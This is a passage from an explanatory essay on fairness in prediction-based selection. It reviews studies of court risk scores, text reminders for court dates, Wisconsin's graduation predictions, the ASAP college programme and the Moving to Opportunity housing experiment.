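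When an institution selects people for need rather than qualifications, unequal conditions give a disadvantaged group a stronger claim to be selected. Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' sample had 1.9 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 1.2, so the more accurately a hospital measures illness, the more help it gives to Black patients. Accurate records thus tend to favour a disadvantaged group in medicine and social services, but to confirm its disadvantage in hiring, lending and admissions. Better measurement, which some critics recommend as a general alternative to statistical parity, is therefore likely to help such groups much more when people are selected for need.

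Even in medicine, an accurate record helps only the people who reach the institution that keeps it. Garimella told HCPLive that getting onto the transplant list remains the main difficulty, and that money and social circumstances can keep patients from a transplant even after a corrected estimate makes them eligible. The late first screenings in Tang and colleagues' breast cancer data suggest a similar barrier. Backdating patients' time on the transplant list also does not prevent end-stage kidney disease. Khazanchi, quoted by Boston Medical Center, points out that doctors diagnose the disease much more often in Black patients, who still do not receive transplants equitably.

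However, recording a qualification is not always separate from acquiring one. Blattner and Nelson describe a cycle in which people with thin credit files cannot get the loans that would add to those files. Similarly, a child labeled gifted is taught differently for several years. Correcting a pupil's record in second grade may therefore change what she can do by the age of 18, whereas correcting it at 18 can only show what her earlier schooling has enabled her to do.

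## Field studies of changing how qualifications are acquired

A better test can find able pupils whom teachers have overlooked, but pupils whom bad schools have failed need better preparation. Studies in courts, schools, colleges and housing have tested ways to change the abilities or behaviour that records describe, and several assigned participants by lottery.

### Looking for causes instead of ranking defendants

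US courts use risk scores to predict which defendants will commit a new crime or miss a hearing. The dispute over COMPAS, one such score, was about whether it is equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, argue that the purpose of the scores matters more. They want courts to use data to find out what causes crime and missed hearings, and what would prevent them. A judge can use a risk score to decide whom to detain, but detention weakens family ties and job prospects, which can make a new offence more likely.

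A model that predicts well can be a poor guide to causes. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example in which heavy policing leads both to more arrests and to resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts arrest, but counselling people about their attitudes would not reduce arrests if the policing stayed the same. A real cause can also fail to predict anything. If nearly every defendant grew up poor, poverty cannot explain why the police rearrested one and not another, so a model will give it little weight even if poverty is the reason most of them are in court.

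Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to identify possible causes and then testing interventions, preferably in randomised trials. In one such trial, in Philadelphia, light supervision in the community reduced new crimes by low-risk offenders more than intensive supervision did. But they cite a survey in which only 16% of criminal justice interventions had been tested in a randomised experiment.

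Prediction is still useful under their proposal, because a service with few places has to choose whom to help. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in Johnson County in which a model ranks people recently in jail by their risk of returning. Each month, a crisis team offers help to 100 people from three levels of risk, without knowing anyone's level. Comparing the levels could show whether the people at highest risk also benefit most, which a prediction alone cannot establish.

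### Redesigned summonses and text reminders

Missed hearings are a good test of the proposal because one plausible cause, that people forget the date or never notice it, is cheap to remove. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, tested two remedies in New York City.

The city's old summons form gave the court date near the bottom, and only the back mentioned the arrest warrant for missing court. The new form moved the date to the top and the warning to the front. Police officers switched forms when they finished a pad or a supervisor handed out new ones, so Fishbane and colleagues could compare the last people each officer gave the old form with the first people that officer gave the new one. Missed hearings fell from 47% to 41%.

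The second study randomly assigned text reminders among 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number. Three messages in the week before the hearing reduced the share who missed it from 37.9% to 29.9%. The most effective version, which combined a warning about arrest with help in planning the day, reduced it to 28%. The fall from 41% to 26% that people sometimes quote for the programme is roughly the result of applying both studies' reductions to a rate of 41%. Neither study measured that fall, and most defendants never received a text.

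The new form costs no more to print than the old one, and texting everyone would cost the city about $4,500 a year. Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the two changes prevented at least 30,000 warrants in three years. Many people who miss court may not know when to come. When the researchers asked New York residents to imagine receiving a summons, 38% of those who saw the new form could later recall the court date, compared with 19% of those who saw the old one.

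Trials elsewhere have had mixed results.

| Trial of text reminders | Rate without them | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, low-level offences | 37.9% missed court | −8.0 |
| A mid-sized US county, traffic and minor offences | 21% missed court | −8.2 |
| Shasta County, California, defendants with housing | 49.5% missed court | −5.3, possibly due to chance |
| Santa Clara County, California, public defenders' clients | 12.1% got a warrant at their first hearing | −2.5 |

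In the second trial, *Tripping through Hoops* (Emanuel and Ho, 2022), basic reminders cost 10 cents per defendant, or about $1.25 for each missed hearing they prevented. However, they did not reduce the number of people who went to jail, probably because the local police did not look for people with warrants for missed hearings. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) found that reminders in Santa Clara reduced the share of clients jailed for missing court from 6.6% to 5.2%, at a cost of about 60 cents a case.

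It is less clear whether reminders narrow gaps between groups. In New York, they reduced missed hearings by 12.5 percentage points among people from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and by 6.4 points among everyone else. The effect did not depend on a neighbourhood's racial make-up, but people from areas with more Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to have given a phone number. In Emanuel and Ho's less serious cases, reminders reduced missed hearings by similar amounts for Black and white defendants, so the relative gap grew. For example, if 30% of one group and 20% of another miss court, and reminders reduce both rates by eight points, to 22% and 12%, the first group goes from being 1.5 times as likely to miss court to 1.8 times as likely.

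Reminders also cannot help people they do not reach. Only 11% of New York defendants gave a phone number, so cutting missed court dates by eight percentage points among them lowered the rate for all defendants by less than one point. In Shasta County, the texts reached only 35% of the homeless defendants they were intended for, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Text Message Reminders on Failure to Appear in Court*. The texts had no effect on homeless defendants, even those who received them. People without a stable home may need personal contact or help with transport more than information.

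Where reminders do work, risk scores should account for them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that many courts' models were trained on data from defendants who got no reminders, so they may overestimate the risk for people who do. A court that adopts reminders but keeps its old model could continue to detain people for a risk it has already reduced.

### Helping individual pupils or whole schools in Wisconsin

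Between 2012 and 2023, Wisconsin gave its public schools a prediction of each middle school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system sorted pupils well by risk. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

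Good predictions did not clearly lead to more graduates. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label, who should have been nearly identical otherwise. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating by about five percentage points, with a plausible range of −2 to 12. Any gain is also hard to explain, because the state collected no systematic data on what schools did with the scores (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

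The scores could even have directed help to the wrong pupils. They understated everyone's chances of graduating, but white pupils' most of all. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80%, white pupils scored around 35% and other pupils around 60%. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have put white pupils ahead of others who were equally at risk. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened any gaps.

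They then asked whether schools needed individual risk scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets, local incomes and average test scores. Of the 11% of pupils each model ranked as most at risk, 61% of the first model's group graduated and 68% of the second's. If help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for anyone not already almost certain to graduate, it will produce as many extra graduates in either group.

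Much depends on that assumption. The pupils the second model selected had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. But a pupil who is failing mathematics may gain more from a tutor than a classmate who is passing. The second model also overlooks struggling pupils at good schools.

Directing help to whole schools allows remedies that cannot be given to one pupil at a time, such as smaller classes. It could also do more to narrow the racial gap in graduation rates. In 2019–20, over 94% of Wisconsin's white pupils graduated on time, compared with 75% of its Black pupils. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Their graduation rates are close to 70%, and over two thirds of their pupils are Black or Hispanic. Raising those rates to 90%, the state average, would prevent about 7% of all dropouts in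 Wisconsin, compared with about 5.5% from raising the graduation rate of pupils labelled high-risk by five percentage points.

Nobody has yet shown how to raise those five schools to 90%. Perdomo and colleagues compared ways of choosing whom to help and did not test a programme for schools. They think the main difficulty is finding anything that reliably changes pupils' lives, since identifying who needs help is fairly easy. They also warn against applying the results, without further research, to places that may be very different socially and geographically, such as New York City.

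### Intensive support for community college students

Accelerated Study in Associate Programs (ASAP), a programme at the City University of New York (CUNY), reliably changes one outcome. It gives community college students up to three years of financial, academic and personal support to raise the share who complete one stage of education, much like the planner's programmes in the economic models of pipelines.

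Starting in 2010, the research organisation MDRC randomly assigned 896 students to either an offer of ASAP or the usual services, and then followed them. It later ran a similar trial at three community colleges in Ohio.

| Share of students with a degree | Offered ASAP | Not offered ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| New York, after 3 years | 40% | 22% |
| New York, after 6 years | 51% | 40% |
| New York, after 14 years | 57.7% | 50.0% |
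| Ohio, after 8 years | 46% | 31% |

The first two rows come from Hill, Sommo and Warner (2023), in *From Degrees to Dollars*, the third from Technical Education Post, and the last from Hill, Warner and Sommo (2025), in *From Learning to Earning*.

The advantage in New York shrank from 18 points to about eight because many students in the comparison group eventually graduated too. ASAP therefore helped some students graduate sooner and helped others who would otherwise never have graduated. A similar programme in Chicago, One Million Degrees, seems to have done more for the latter group. Its effects persisted after eight years, and *Unpacking the Long-Term Impact of Holistic Supports for Community College Students* (2026) concludes that participants completed more degrees rather than just finishing faster.

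More degrees did not always bring higher pay. Arnold Ventures, which has paid for the programme's expansion, acknowledged in its *Statement on MDRC Study of CUNY Accelerated Study in Associate Programs (ASAP)* (August 2026) that the programme had not raised the New York students' average cumulative earnings. In Ohio, students offered the programme earned 14% more in the eighth year than those who were not, according to MDRC's *Ohio Programs Based on CUNY’s Accelerated Study in Associate Programs (ASAP)* (2025).

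The New York result is weaker evidence against ASAP than it appears. After 14 years, only about eight in every 100 students had a degree because of the programme. Even if a degree raised each of those students' pay by 25%, average pay would rise by only 2%, which a trial of 896 people would probably not detect. The Ohio result seems too large for extra degrees alone to explain. The programme produced 15 extra graduates per 100 students, so if degrees were the only cause of the 14% rise in average earnings, each extra graduate's earnings would have had to nearly double. The programme may also have helped students who would have graduated anyway, for instance by getting them into work sooner or on to a bachelor's degree, and chance may have inflated the estimate.

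ASAP costs far more than a text message. *Accelerated Study in Associate Programs (ASAP) and Accelerate, Complete, Engage (ACE)* lists costs of $13,838 for New York and $8,030 for Ohio, and Straight Talk on Evidence specifies that the Ohio figure is the total per student over three years. But MDRC found after three years that the Ohio program had increased graduations so much that each degree cost less than under the usual services.

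MDRC also found that the Ohio programmes helped various types of students, including both those who needed remedial classes and those who did not. This makes ASAP widely useful, but a programme that helps everyone equally does not close a gap. In the worked example, 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. If ASAP added 18 points to both, the figures would rise to 68% and 48%, leaving the gap at 20 points. If only B received it, the gap would shrink to 2 points. A college could partly close the gap without choosing students by race if it offered the programme to those with low incomes and a larger share of B than of A was eligible.

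The programme has so far worked well as it has expanded. Ohio's colleges reproduced the gains in graduation at a lower cost, and 90 institutions in 11 states are now adopting the model, according to CCRC, a research centre at Columbia University. It is still unknown whether so many colleges can all provide the same intensive support.

### Moving to Opportunity

ASAP starts after high school, when much of the difference between groups already exists. The Moving to Opportunity experiment tested a change much earlier in life. Between 1994 and 1998, the US government held a lottery among 4,604 poor families in public housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Some won a housing voucher that they could use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%, some won an ordinary voucher, and the rest received no voucher. Most of the families were Black or Hispanic.

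The experiment's early results showed that the parents' health had improved, but neither they nor the children old enough to work earned more. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (2016), by Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz, followed the younger children into adulthood. Children who were under 13 when their families entered the lottery, and who moved with the restricted voucher, earned $3,477 (31%) more a year in their mid-twenties than similar children in the comparison group. They were also more likely to go to college.

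Teenagers gained nothing from the same move and may have ended up slightly worse off. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving disrupts any child's life, and that older children spend too few years in the new neighbourhood for its benefits to make up for the disruption.

Because a lottery assigned the vouchers, this is strong evidence that a child's surroundings affect what she can later do, which is hard to show by observational comparisons of neighbourhoods. It does not show that vouchers would close the gap between racial groups. The children who moved earned only about $14,700 a year in their mid-twenties, even after a gain of 31%. The experiment compared poor families with one another, so it could not measure how far the children remained behind those from richer homes.

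Vouchers are difficult to expand, too. Only about half the families offered the restricted voucher managed to use it. A few thousand families can move without changing their new neighborhoods, but a few million could push up rents there or lead existing residents to leave. Families who stay behind still have the same schools and streets. Improving those would reach them, but the experiment did not test that policy.

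### Adults who apply today

How long an upstream intervention takes to work depends on what it changes. Text reminders work within days. ASAP takes about three years to produce its first large gain in degrees, and Moving to Opportunity took about 15 years or more to raise earnings. Reserving posts for women in Indian villages closed the gender gap in schooling within two election cycles.

Some differences also start too early for interventions aimed at teenagers to prevent them. *A broader view of discrimination* describes a study in which children as young as six already held the stereotype that brilliance is male and chose their activities accordingly. An employer hiring engineers this year cannot undo those effects, however much responsibility employers have for intervening earlier.

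Of these programmes, ASAP offers the most to adults who need a new skill. About 30% of the Ohio students were 24 or older when they enrolled. ASAP also supports students after they enter college, so an institution could combine it with equal selection rates. A university that lowered its cut-off for a disadvantaged group could give the extra students ASAP's advice, money and teaching, which would make the leg-up effect in Zhang and colleagues' model more likely. This is reasonable to try, but nobody can yet be sure it would work, because MDRC tested ASAP at community colleges, which generally admit anyone with a high school qualification. Students at a selective university might face harder courses and stronger classmates.

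Such support comes too late for someone who applies today for a job that she would have to do well from the first day.
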